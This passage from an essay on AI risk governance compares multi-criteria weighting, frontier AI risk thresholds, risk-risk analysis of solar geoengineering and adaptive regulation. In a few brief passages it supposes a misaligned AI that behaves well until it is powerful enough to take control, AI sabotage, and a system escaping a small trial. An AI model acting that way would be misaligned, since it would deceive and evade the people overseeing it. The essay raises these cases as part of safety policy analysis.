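Multi-criteria analysis gives each harm a weight and adds up the weighted scores. With equal weights, the supervised release gets 5.7, the delay 5 and full release 4.7. The weights are exchange rates between the harms, but the analyst can vary them to see when the answer changes. If misuse and concentration of power always share the remaining weight equally, the supervised release is best until extinction has more than half of the total weight, after which the delay is best. People who disagree about the weights may therefore still agree on a policy. The analyst has to choose the scores as carefully as the weights, because a difference of 5 points might represent a large change in the risk of misuse and a tiny change in the risk of extinction. Ziosi and colleagues consider methods of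 this kind largely untested for frontier AI.

Someone still has to choose the weights, which is a reason to involve the public. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* describes a 2023 exercise, run with OpenAI, in which people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. This result is less useful for ranking harms, but it suggests that people care about who decides as well as about the outcome. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* recommends deliberative polls, in which participants learn about a question and discuss it before they answer, and reports that this leaves them better able to weigh competing considerations. Deliberation can make a contestable choice of weights more legitimate, even though there is no common unit for it to discover. That legitimacy is limited because foreigners and future generations bear some of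 the risk but do not take part.

### Whether every choice implies a ranking

Defenders of a single scale can reply that regulators rank these harms even if they don't admit it. A regulator who funds the safeguard against the epidemic instead of the one against the dictatorship has in effect decided that the epidemic is worse. McCay's *Apples, Oranges, and AGI* argues that incommensurable values could be an obstacle to aligning AI. A reader objected that almost any action might trade one such value against another, so people who could not compare them could never act.

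This does not follow, because choosing an option does not show that it was better. Under the theory of rational choice called optimising, people should choose an option only if it is at least as good as every alternative, while under maximising they may choose any option as long as no alternative is better. Raz's musician could reasonably have become a lawyer, and he did not discover that music was the better career by taking up the clarinet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang rejects maximising because she thinks a justified choice requires some positive relation between the options. She counts parity as such a relation, so she too can accept the musician's choice without ranking music above law.

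The same reader could also argue that people who are unsure whether two values are comparable should act on the possibility that they are, because if they are not, there is no reason to favour either option. But people would still need an exchange rate between the two values. Someone who thinks the dictatorship might be as bad as 10,000 deaths, or as bad as a million, still does not know which safeguard to fund.

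The defenders' reply is stronger when a regulator makes many choices. Suppose she funds the safeguard that prevents 100,000 deaths, switches to the one that protects elections, and later switches to a cheaper health measure that prevents only 99,000 deaths. Neither switch was to an option worse than the one she left, but a thousand more people die than if she had kept the first safeguard. The philosopher John Broome answers that when she chose the elections safeguard over the better health measure, she also chose it over any less effective health measure. She may change her mind, but she should then disown the earlier decision.

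This is a good reason for a public agency to publish the comparisons behind its decisions and follow them in later cases. If it did so for long enough, its decisions would imply rough exchange rates between risks, much as the EPA's past decisions on pesticides let economists infer a price per life. The agency would have chosen these rates itself and could revise them in public.

### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

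AI companies and governments already face these problems when they decide how much risk to accept. A risk threshold is an explicit limit on that risk. It might require, for example, that a model not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a certain size by more than a set number of percentage points. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, favour using the same units for different AI risks, but warn that setting thresholds involves "thorny normative judgments".

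Older industries show that using the same unit to measure risks still leaves much to judgement. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between those limits, operators usually have to make the risk as low as is reasonably practicable, which means weighing safety against its cost. Koessler and colleagues report that the accepted yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people varies by a factor of 100,000, from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

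Part of the variation comes from how strongly regulators dislike large accidents. Under a Dutch rule, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. In the three-harm example, the 10 million deaths were slightly worse than the extinction risk when counting only people alive today. If the Dutch rule applied to harms this large, the extinction risk would exceed its limit by about 670 times as much as the 10 million deaths would, because the rule gives much more weight to losing many lives at once.

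AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which specify what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that these thresholds contain an implicit decision about how much risk to tolerate. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for sabotage by misaligned systems, and for automated research that could upset the global balance of power, but it does not put these harms on a common numerical scale. Anthropic also commits to explaining in its risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. This requires weighing very different things against each other, and the policy does not specify the weights.

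California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. These figures should not be read as valuing each victim at $20 million. Still, legislators had to decide which harms to count, and a takeover of a government that injured nobody and damaged no property would not meet either test.

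Separate thresholds also leave open how to judge a model as a whole. Ziosi and colleagues consider it unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Some other industries accept an increase in one risk if they reduce other risks by at least as much. A developer who followed that practice could offset a greater danger from biological weapons with better protection against cyberattacks, but would have to decide how many cyberattacks are as bad as a pandemic. A developer who refused all such offsets would avoid that decision but would sometimes reject the safer model.

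Experts agree more about who should set thresholds than about how to justify them. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, they rated the idea that companies alone should set thresholds at −1.43 and the idea of a single threshold for unacceptable risk at −0.67. About a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks as the first gap in AI regulation.

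These thresholds limit the risks of a model, but not the risks of withholding it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommends considering benefits once the potential harms are understood. That would account for patients who wait longer for a cure, but not necessarily for the danger from a reckless rival developer. Anthropic gives that danger as its reason for no longer promising to keep its own models' risk at an acceptable level regardless of what other developers do. It argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Comparing the risks of pausing and continuing does not require weighing lives against freedom, because both could lead to the same kinds of catastrophe, but it does require estimating what rivals would do.

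## The dispute over risk-risk analysis of solar geoengineering

Researchers have already applied risk-risk analysis to solar geoengineering, another speculative technology that would affect the whole world and that one country might use alone. Also called solar radiation modification, it means reflecting a small share of sunlight back into space to cool the Earth. Jonathan Wiener, who helped to invent risk-risk analysis, co-wrote several of these studies. Their most detailed critic, Duncan McLaren, has signed a proposal for an international agreement not to use the technology. The dispute is about both climate policy and what risk-risk analysis can do when nobody has experience of the technology it assesses.

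### A cheap way to cool the planet

The best-studied technique would put sulphur dioxide or similar particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did this naturally, releasing about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide and cooling the world by 0.3 to 0.5°C over the next two years. Felgenhauer, Bala and colleagues (2022), in *Solar Radiation Modification*, estimate that doing it deliberately would cost a few billion dollars a year once the equipment exists. Many governments could afford that, so one country could impose a cooler climate on everybody else. Cutting emissions has the opposite problem, because each country would rather let others pay.

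The particles stay up for only a year or two, so somebody would have to keep replacing them. Termination shock is the rapid warming that would follow if the replacement stopped while greenhouse gas levels were still high. Mitigation displacement means that governments or companies cut emissions less because they expect geoengineering to limit the warming. The two can combine into lock-in, because smaller emissions cuts increase both the amount of artificial cooling needed and the warming that would follow if it stopped.

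### What the analyses did

Felgenhauer and colleagues compared a world that uses geoengineering with one that does not. They took climate change as the target risk and reviewed modelling studies on 27 physical factors, from extreme heat to coral bleaching. Geoengineering would reduce many hazards, including heatwaves and the loss of Arctic sea ice, but it would do almost nothing about ocean acidification. Findings on crop yields conflicted. The countervailing risks included more acid rain at high latitudes and a delay of 25 to 50 years in the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. Felgenhauer and colleagues also discussed war, mitigation displacement, termination shock and injustice.

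All three of their scenarios begin in 2040, with warming at about 1.5°C. In "peak shaving", countries cut emissions deeply and use geoengineering to hold the temperature at 1.5°C until greenhouse gas levels fall. In "half-warming", they make moderate cuts and use geoengineering to halve the remaining rise. In "dependency", they make very small cuts and need more artificial cooling every decade.

Climate models supplied numbers for many of the physical effects, but nothing comparable existed for the political ones. To compare the two, the authors placed each side effect on a chart of likelihood and severity, and called the positions "speculative estimates". They judged changes in regional rainfall, especially in the Asian monsoon, to be among the greatest risks. They thought war or termination shock could be disastrous, but considered termination shock very unlikely if countries built spare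 capacity. They did not add up the risks.

They still tentatively concluded that a low or moderate amount of geoengineering combined with deep emissions cuts might do best. Each further step of cooling probably removes less climate risk than the one before, while the side effects keep growing. Suppose three equal steps remove 10, 6 and 3 units of climate risk, and each adds 4 units of other risk. The world should stop after two steps, because the third would add more risk than it removes.

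This conclusion depends on how the side effects grow. If the first step causes most of the political trouble, it might add 15 units of risk and each later step only 1. A small deployment of one step is then the worst choice, because it leaves the world 5 units worse off, while two steps leave it no better or worse than before and three leave it 2 units better off. The authors say that nobody knows how the side effects actually grow, and they suggest that the risk of conflict might grow less than proportionally with the amount of cooling. The case for moderation therefore relies on the risks they were least able to measure.

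*Practical Paths to Risk-Risk Analysis of Solar Radiation Modification* (2025), by Felgenhauer and others, divides the analysis into four steps. Analysts specify the actions to compare, list the important benefits and harms of each, estimate the likelihood, size, timing and distribution of the risks, and then compare the results. They also count a smaller benefit than expected as a risk, which matters because solar geoengineering might not work as well as modelled. Felgenhauer and others made a first attempt at all four steps for one aerosol programme, compared with a scenario without it, and recommended an international assessment.

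### McLaren's objections and the 2026 reply

In *Governing Emerging Solar Geoengineering* (2023), McLaren accepts that there are sound reasons to compare the risks of geoengineering with the risks of going without it, but he objects to how analysts have made the comparison. He developed these objections at greater length in 2025. Borsuk, Felgenhauer and Wiener replied to him and other critics in *Risk-Risk Analysis and SRM* (2026).

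One complaint is that the comparison reduces the options to geoengineering or climate disaster. In Legal Planet's *Comparing the Risks of Climate Change and Geoengineering*, McLaren quotes the economist Gernot Wagner, who compared the risks of geoengineering with those of "unmitigated climate change", as if nobody would cut emissions any further. The 2022 report did vary the emissions cuts, but it then assessed what geoengineering could do about the remaining risk. McLaren wanted to know how much of that risk other measures could remove more safely.

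Borsuk and colleagues answer that a well-designed analysis compares many options, including combinations of them. *Multi-Risk Governance of Solar Radiation Modification* (Wiener, Felgenhauer and Borsuk, 2025) also lists the side effects of emissions cuts and of adaptation, such as the damage sea walls do to marine ecosystems. It compares aerosols with a sunshade in space, which would avoid acid rain and ozone loss but might start a race for the best orbit. This meets the objection about missing options. However, the paper does not estimate the size of these risks, so the wider comparison does not show which option is best.

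McLaren also argues that measurable harms draw attention away from political ones. The 2022 report has about twelve pages on physical effects and two on the main societal risks. Even the physical estimates depend on a political assumption, because most models assume a single, competent decision-maker. A less careful government might put particles into only one hemisphere. SRM360's *Risk-Risk Analysis* says this would shift tropical rainfall, with severe consequences.

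Defenders of risk-risk analysis correctly reply that it can include harms that nobody can quantify, and that recent studies have given prominence to geopolitics. But an analyst who includes a risk still has to decide how much it matters. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* treats the danger of a sudden, permanent stop as central to whether geoengineering is viable. If a programme has to run for 60 years, a 1 percent annual chance of such a stop adds up to a 45 percent chance over the whole period, while a 0.1 percent annual chance adds up to about 6 percent. An economist can put either annual figure into a model, but climate physics cannot show which is right.

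McLaren's objection about interactions is harder to answer. Analysts often treat the warming that geoengineering would offset as fixed, although the prospect of geoengineering may itself change it. Suppose the world is heading for 2.5°C of warming and geoengineering would reduce that by 1°C. The choice appears to be between 1.5°C and 2.5°C. But if governments relax their efforts to cut emissions and the underlying warming rises to 3°C, geoengineering reduces it only to 2°C, and half the benefit is lost. If the programme then stops permanently, the world reaches 3°C, which is worse than if the programme had never started. Judged by expected temperature alone, geoengineering is still the better choice unless the chance of such a stop is above 50 percent. The real threshold is lower, because sudden warming does more damage than gradual warming.

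Felgenhauer and colleagues recognise mitigation displacement but play it down, citing ten studies that did not find it. The examples they describe are a game-theory model, in which the prospect of risky geoengineering makes countries cut emissions more, and research on public opinion. Neither is good evidence of what a government that depends on oil exports would do. The critics have no reliable estimate of the effect either. In their reply, Borsuk and colleagues agree that each policy can change incentives and later choices, and say that analysts should take this into account. They do not explain how to estimate the effect, and this omission is the weakest part of their reply.

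The last objection is that the framing favours deployment. McLaren says that analysts should not compare well-governed geoengineering with failing emissions policy. For example, none of the three scenarios from 2022 ends in termination. States might also use geoengineering for reasons other than protecting the climate, such as continuing to sell fossil fuels. McLaren is also suspicious of risk-risk arguments here because American opponents of regulation used them in earlier decades.

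Borsuk and colleagues reply that studying an option is not the same as endorsing it. Their analyses have drawn attention to the dangers of geoengineering, and refusing to study it would not stop a country from deploying it in a hurry. This is a good answer to people who want no research at all, but it doesn't address the complaint about lopsided scenarios, since even an analyst who opposes deployment could choose scenarios that make it look too good. Analysts can fix this fairly simply by adding a scenario in which geoengineering goes badly and one in which emissions policy goes well.

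The two sides also disagree about the public's role. Borsuk and colleagues consider the analysis necessary for successful democratic participation, because without it nobody would know which groups a policy affects. This goes too far, because people who live under a changing monsoon may know of harms that analysts have missed. That is one reason McLaren wants participants to help set the terms of the discussion.

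### Narrow and broad risk-risk analysis

Much of the disagreement arises because "risk-risk analysis" can mean either a narrow or a broad comparison. In the narrow version, analysts compare the risks of geoengineering with the risks of climate change without it, and hold everything else equal. For example, *A Risk‐Risk Assessment of Climate Extremes* (Wanser, 2025) compares greenhouse warming with aerosol injection in one climate model. The broad version also includes other policies, political effects, the distribution of harm and how these interact. *Risk–risk governance in a low-carbon future* (2022) is closer to the broad version, since it covers institutional and behavioural tradeoffs as well as environmental ones.

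Borsuk and colleagues say that their critics have attacked the narrow version, whereas they recommend the broad one. They call risk-risk analysis "not a prescriptive decision rule" and say that people can combine it with cost-benefit analysis, precaution or theories of justice. The broad version avoids several of McLaren's objections because it can include any option and any kind of harm, and does not require a common scale for harms that may be incommensurable.

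But a broad risk-risk analysis no longer yields an answer. Someone who maximises expected value might accept a small chance of termination shock in return for less warming, while someone who follows maximin might reject geoengineering because of that chance. Both could carry out the analysis without a mistake and agree on every entry. The analysis would organise their debate by showing who might be hurt and where the evidence is thin, but they would have to settle it in some other way.

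This concedes less than it may seem to, because Graham and Wiener didn't offer a formula in 1995 either. Still, it is somewhat unsatisfying to defend a method by describing how a good analyst would use it, because defenders can then answer criticism of any lopsided study by saying that a better one would have been balanced. It seems fairer to judge the method by the studies people actually produce. Those studies have become broader since 2022, much as McLaren wanted, but their treatment of politics still consists largely of lists.

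### What carries over to AI

McLaren's demand for symmetry applies to the one-year delay, because the result depends on which option the analyst assumes will be carried out well. An analyst will favour the delay if they assume that every rival would respect it and that a release would be reckless, but will favour release if they assume that it would be carefully tested and that only careful developers would observe a delay.

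Displacement and termination shock also have counterparts in AI. Developers who expect a technical cure for misalignment may take less care in the meantime. The abrupt advance that Bostrom fears at the end of a pause resembles the rapid warming that would follow if people stopped replenishing the particles that had masked it. In both cases, how dangerous it is to stop depends on what people did while the measure was in force.

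Felgenhauer and colleagues also point out that if the same unknown affects two strategies, analysts may be able to tell which is riskier without knowing how risky either is. For the one-year delay, assuming that the same unknown affects the dangers of a company's own AI and a rival's narrowed the range of results but did not show whether the delay helped.

McLaren contrasts this sort of expert calculation with the methods of security planners, who use war games and worst cases because their opponents can learn. He expects expert calculation to underestimate the dangers of geoengineering, and security planning to exaggerate them and discourage open research. AI has more strategic adversaries than geoengineering does, so war games are probably more useful for it, but they could discourage open research on AI too.

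Solar geoengineering and AI create different incentives to act alone. A country that cools the planet also cools it for its rivals, so apart from prestige it may gain little by being first. A country or company that builds the most capable AI may gain a lasting advantage, which gives others a stronger reason to race. A geoengineering programme would also be easier to detect than AI development. Instruments might pick up even a small amount of aerosol in the stratosphere, although its effect on global temperature could take two or three decades to establish. Wiener and colleagues propose an international monitoring system that supporters and critics could both accept. Inspectors could monitor large data centres in a similar way, but they would find improvements in algorithms much harder to detect.

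Another difference is that geoengineering is a proposed remedy for a danger that scientists have measured for decades, while advanced AI is the source of the danger that a delay is meant to reduce. People still disagree about whether that danger is large. But someone who takes disease as the target risk can present AI as the remedy.

The largest difference is that AI has no equivalent of a climate model. Climate researchers can simulate the effect of a given quantity of sulphur dioxide, compare the results of several models and check them against the Pinatubo eruption. They disagree about clouds and regional rainfall, but they can usually identify the process in dispute. No accepted theory predicts what an AI system with ten times today's computing power would do, and no past event resembles the release of such a system closely enough to test a theory. The narrow comparison, which at least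 gives climate researchers numerical estimates of the physical effects, is therefore mostly unavailable for AI. An analyst would have to begin with the kinds of risk that the 2022 report covered in two pages.

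## Regulation designed to be revised

A regulator who writes a rule for advanced AI this year will probably get parts of it wrong. Under adaptive regulation, the regulator also decides in advance how to review the rule and change it as evidence arrives.

Rules that nobody plans to revise can stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. When engineers understood metal casting poorly, regulators required extra metal in cast parts as a margin for error. Engineers now understand casting well, but the requirement remains, according to the International Risk Governance Council's conference report *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016).

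### What makes a rule adaptive

*Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) sets two conditions for planned adaptation: a prior commitment to reconsider the rule from scratch, and a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review.

A one-year delay of an AI model doesn't meet these conditions by itself. It becomes adaptive if the regulator says at the start which tests will take place during the year, which results would lead to release or a longer delay, and who will decide. Similarly, a trial release is adaptive only if someone has arranged to act on its results. A law that merely lets an official change a rule at any time isn't adaptive, because the official may never look at the evidence.

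A revisable rule needs someone to monitor its effects and a date or event that triggers the review. The regulator also needs a prepared response to the likely findings, the legal authority to carry it out, and a plan for what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. Under a sunset clause, a rule lapses on a set date unless legislators renew it. That default is sensible for a tax break but worse for a rule that guards against irreversible harm. Wiener (2017) notes in *Risk Regulation and Future Learning* that irreversible harm may justify acting first and studying afterwards. A restriction would then stay in force until the evidence showed it was unnecessary.

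Few rules are adaptive in this sense. McCray and colleagues examined 32 American initiatives for revising rules and found only five that met both conditions. For six of the others, they could not confirm that any agency had carried out the regular reviews it had promised. Every president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules, but progress has been slow. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, attribute this partly to a mismatch between the reviews' goals and the institutions that conduct them.

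### Soot, car safety and air crashes

The American standard for soot and other fine particles in the air is the best developed of the five. In 1977, Congress required the EPA to review its air-quality standards every five years. EPA staff summarise the research on a pollutant's health effects, a committee of outside scientists checks the summary, and officials then decide whether to propose a new limit. Congress also gave the agency extra money for research on particles, and the resulting ten-year programme concentrated on questions the EPA would have to answer in its next reviews.

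Scheduled reviews changed the EPA's standard for airborne particles considerably. At first it covered all suspended particles, because people were worried about visible black smoke. Studies then linked illness more closely to small particles, so the EPA switched to those under 10 micrometres across and later set a limit for those under 2.5. But the agency fell behind the five-year review schedule and began several reviews of its air standards only after lawsuits led to court orders.

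The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration also studied how its past rules had affected road safety and published a series of reports. The staff whom McCray and colleagues interviewed knew of no case in which the agency had used these studies to adjust a rule. The researchers call this "learning without changing". The agency apparently had no procedure for reopening a rule when a study came out.

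In air safety, reviews are triggered by events rather than set dates. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams of investigators ready to examine every civil air crash, and also studies near misses. It can only recommend changes, but the authorities have adopted more than 80 percent of its recommendations across all forms of transport. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10 aircraft failed in flight and critics accused the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House of resisting the board's advice. All five adaptive programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule, which makes it harder for an agency to interpret the evidence to favour its own earlier decision.

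### Adaptive licensing of medicines

Under a traditional licence, a drug passes from small trials to general use in one step, and nobody then systematically records what happens to most of the patients who take it. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) outlines an alternative called adaptive licensing. The regulator approves the drug earlier, but conditionally and only for patients whose likely benefit justifies the risk. Doctors record these patients' results in registries and electronic health records. Researchers analyse the results, and the regulator revises the drug's label and licence based on what they find.

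The records matter because trials miss rare side effects. If a drug injures one patient in 5,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has only an 18 percent chance of including even one such patient. A registry of 50,000 patients would include about ten.

The European Medicines Agency has tried a form of revisable regulation called adaptive pathways. IRGC reports that the agency grants approval in stages but keeps the same standards for judging benefits and risks. A company could widen access to an AI model in the same way if it could withdraw the model and any harm were mostly confined to the model's users.

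### Gradual adoption

The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that people should adopt a dangerous technology gradually while they are still learning about it. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may bring a disaster, meaning it turns out to have very harmful uses. The sectors using it would then suffer damage in proportion to how advanced it was, and some could not switch back. A planner who cares only about average outcomes decides when each sector should switch.

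People in this model learn as time passes, whether or not anyone adopts the technology. Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ the rate at which it would arrive if it is. As long as no disaster occurs, μ falls at a rate of λμ(1 − μ) a year. Suppose μ starts at 20 percent and a coming disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ is about 8 percent, and after 40 it is about 3 percent.

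A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from being unable to switch back after a disaster. The sectors that would lose the least switch first, and adoption usually speeds up as the planner grows more confident. In the paper's example, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, people discount the future at 4 percent, and half the sectors using the new technology could not switch back. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent.

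By the paper's formula, if a technology improves faster, the first sectors should switch to it sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the rest should adopt it more slowly. After 40 years, only about 30 percent of sectors should be using it, compared with 78 percent for a technology that improves more slowly. Waiting makes sense because faster improvement makes a later disaster more damaging. And if the benefits grow almost as fast as people discount them, most of their value lies in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses little of it. This result holds only if the damage would be large. In sectors where it would be smaller than the output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

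Companies that bear only part of the damage a new technology causes will adopt it too early. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a different tax for each sector could correct this, but the government would need detailed knowledge of the damage. A simpler policy would let low-damage sectors adopt the technology freely and keep it out of high-damage sectors until a set date.

The planner in this model hardly needs adaptive regulation. Until a disaster strikes, she learns only that none has happened yet, so she could publish the whole timetable in advance, with an order to switch back wherever possible after a disaster. Her restraint also makes a disaster less damaging but no less likely. Both features follow from the assumption that people learn about the danger only as time passes. The paper leaves learning from adoption to later work.

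### Learning by using AI

Gans (2024) examines that case in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. A laboratory test could show how well a chatbot answers pupils' questions, but it would show much less about how schools change once every pupil has one.

His model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it, so full adoption always reveals whether AI is harmful. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but also damage of 3 in each period if AI is harmful. Ignoring discounting, if people could not learn whether AI is harmful, they should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below one in three.

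If people can learn and can also reverse their decision, they should adopt AI fully whenever the chance of harm is at most 50 percent. At 40 percent, they lose 0.2 on average in the first period (1 − 0.4 × 3) but gain 0.6 on average in the second, because there is a 60 percent chance that AI proves safe and brings a benefit of 1, and they give it up otherwise.

If adoption is irreversible, it is often best to start with part of the economy. At a 30 percent chance of harm, people who can learn should start with about 58 percent of the economy, while those who can't should adopt AI everywhere at once. At a 35 percent chance, people who can learn should start with about 46 percent of the economy, and those who can't should reject AI. Above a chance of roughly 38 percent, both groups should reject it.

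The table gives Gans's general results for the first period, compared with a case where nobody learns. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI on the present evidence.

| How people learn | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| From laboratory tests or the passage of time | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

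Gans assumes that harm is proportional to adoption, so a trial in a tenth of the economy risks a tenth of the damage. This assumption is reasonable for the harms he mainly has in mind, such as job losses and misinformation, but it would be badly wrong for a system that could escape from a small trial and do as much damage as one in general use.

### Speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a company can scale up a technology but never scale it back. The technology is either good or bad for society. The company learns about this by scaling up and by waiting, and it learns at least as much as the regulator does. Compared with society, the company may gain more from success or suffer less from harm. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants.

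The regulator could tax the company, cap the technology at a fixed level or try something more complicated. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. It caps how far the company may scale up by each date, and the cap changes as public evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap by working out what she would do if she controlled the technology and had only the public evidence.

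The regulator can't guarantee a better result than this, because the company may know nothing that she doesn't. The harder part of the proof is showing that she never does worse on average when the company knows more. Suppose that the company and society each gain 10 from scaling up if the technology is good, but that the company loses 20 and society loses 100 if it is bad. The company will hold back if it thinks the chance of harm is above one in three, while holding back is better for society above one in eleven. So whenever the company chooses to go slower than the limit, that choice is also better for society. The limit doesn't make use of everything the company knows, though, since a company that puts the chance of harm at 20 percent will still go as fast as the regulator allows.

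If the technology has finitely many levels, the speed limit is also the only one of the policies with this guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace. This is useful when people expect a rule to change, because a company might otherwise adjust its behaviour now to influence the next version.

The guarantee covers ignorance about the company, but it doesn't remove deep uncertainty about the technology. In the model, the regulator and the company start with the same probability that the technology is bad. The sceptics and the worried group from the 2023 project would start with very different probabilities and so set very different limits. The model also has only one company, so no competitor can overtake it while it obeys the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them.

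### The costs of revising rules

An adaptive rule costs more to run than a fixed one. Wiener, drawing on a 2019 chapter he wrote with Lori Bennear, lists the costs of collecting data, analysing it and deciding again, and of instability for people who invested because of the rule. He recommends adaptive regulation mainly where conditions are likely to change or people are likely to learn a lot. For example, if a review costs $10 million and one in five finds an improvement worth $100 million, the average benefit is $20 million per review, twice the cost. If only one in twenty does, the average benefit is $5 million, half the cost. Wiener adds that reviews should look for countervailing risks as well as check whether the target risk has fallen.

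Many of those involved prefer a stable rule, even a poor one. A company may put off buying expensive equipment if the requirement for it could disappear in five years. According to IRGC, companies also fear that revisions will only make rules stricter, while regulators fear that changes will look arbitrary and encourage demands for deregulation. McCray and colleagues speculate that public-interest groups expect to be at a disadvantage if they have to fight industry over the same rule repeatedly. In the cases McCray's team found, the pressure for adaptive regulation came from outside the agencies.

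A regulator can reduce the instability by announcing in advance which findings would change the rule, but won't anticipate everything. In 2012, American officials set fuel-economy targets up to 2025, partly to protect drivers from rising fuel prices. Oil prices then fell, which put the original case for the targets in doubt before the planned review had begun.

The evidence may also come too late. If the EPA is late in reviewing its limit on soot, people breathe dirty air for longer, but the soot doesn't become more dangerous. AI systems improve between reviews, so a rule reviewed every five years could be obsolete long before its first review. A failed safety test could trigger a review sooner, if the test detects the danger.

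### Near misses and existential risks

Wiener accepts that adaptive learning may be a risky strategy for dangers that could end civilisation. After a regional disaster, though, people elsewhere can learn from what happened and do better next time.

Adaptive regulation could still help with an existential risk if people learned about it from near misses. If near misses are 20 times as common as catastrophes and the two occur in random order, there is about a 95 percent chance that a near miss comes first. If they are equally common, the chance is 50 percent. But some AI failures may give little warning. A misaligned system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take control would produce few near misses, and a regulator who relaxed the rules after each quiet year would make the danger worse.

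### Whether safety measures postpone failure

Safety measures could also remove the warnings, by preventing small failures but not the large one. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, compare AI development to a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her to climb higher but would not stop her from falling eventually. It would be wrong to give it to her, because she would fall from a greater height. Their argument about AI has four premises:

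1. A safety failure will certainly occur.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that people should not adopt safety measures. The three philosophers offer this as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. They suggest counting any event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths as a failure.

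The first premise is the easiest to doubt, since good safety measures might prevent failure altogether. The faster the harm grows, the better they must be. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and is certain without safety measures. If a later failure would kill 50,000, the measures must bring the chance of failure below 20 percent to be worthwhile. If it would kill a million, they must bring it below 1 percent.

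Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve fast enough. Safety depends on fallible people and devices, and it gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Even if an AI system's power to protect people kept pace with its power to harm them, a brief imbalance could be disastrous. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't make a failure certain. Cappelen and colleagues also say that nobody can be sure of an AI apocalypse, because a superintelligent system might ignore humanity.

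Another response is to limit the damage from a failure. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures, such as developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI system is about to release. They also grant that fixing handles to the cliff might be a good idea, since the climber could grab one as she fell. But they doubt that people could limit the damage from the most powerful systems. Such measures may also encourage developers to build more powerful systems sooner.

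People might also learn from the first failure and prevent later ones. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. This reply works if each failure sends developers back to the start, as a fall returns a climber to the ground. But after an accident, AI developers still have their chips and models, and may continue from where they were. The early failure is then an extra disaster that doesn't prevent the later one.

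The philosophers discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town and a city. Someone can save the village, but nobody can save the town or the city. They agree that saving the village is right, even though it makes the terrorist's first attack larger. They doubt that AI disasters are as independent of one another, because a small one might lead to precautions that prevent a larger one. That is possible, but investigating near misses and deliberately provoking failures in tests could provide some of the same warnings without the deaths.

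The argument is strongest against measures that make AI seem safe enough to scale up quickly, and much less strong against a speed limit, which keeps systems weaker while people look for faults. Cappelen and colleagues list restrictions on hardware and bans on some AI research among the policies their argument might support.

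## Adaptive rules for frontier AI in practice

AI companies already use a simple kind of adaptive rule called an if-then commitment. A developer picks a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and says in advance what it will do if a model has it. For instance, a company might promise that if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, it will protect the weights from theft and set up a way to block dangerous requests before releasing the model. If those safeguards were not ready, it would hold the model back or stop training.

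People who disagree about the odds can still agree on such a rule. Someone who thinks the capability is decades away expects the promise to be no burden, while someone who expects the capability next year thinks the promise will soon matter. But somebody has to choose the threshold, measure the model against it and act on the result, perhaps with a competitor close behind. All three steps proved difficult at Anthropic in 2026.

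### A threshold for accelerating research

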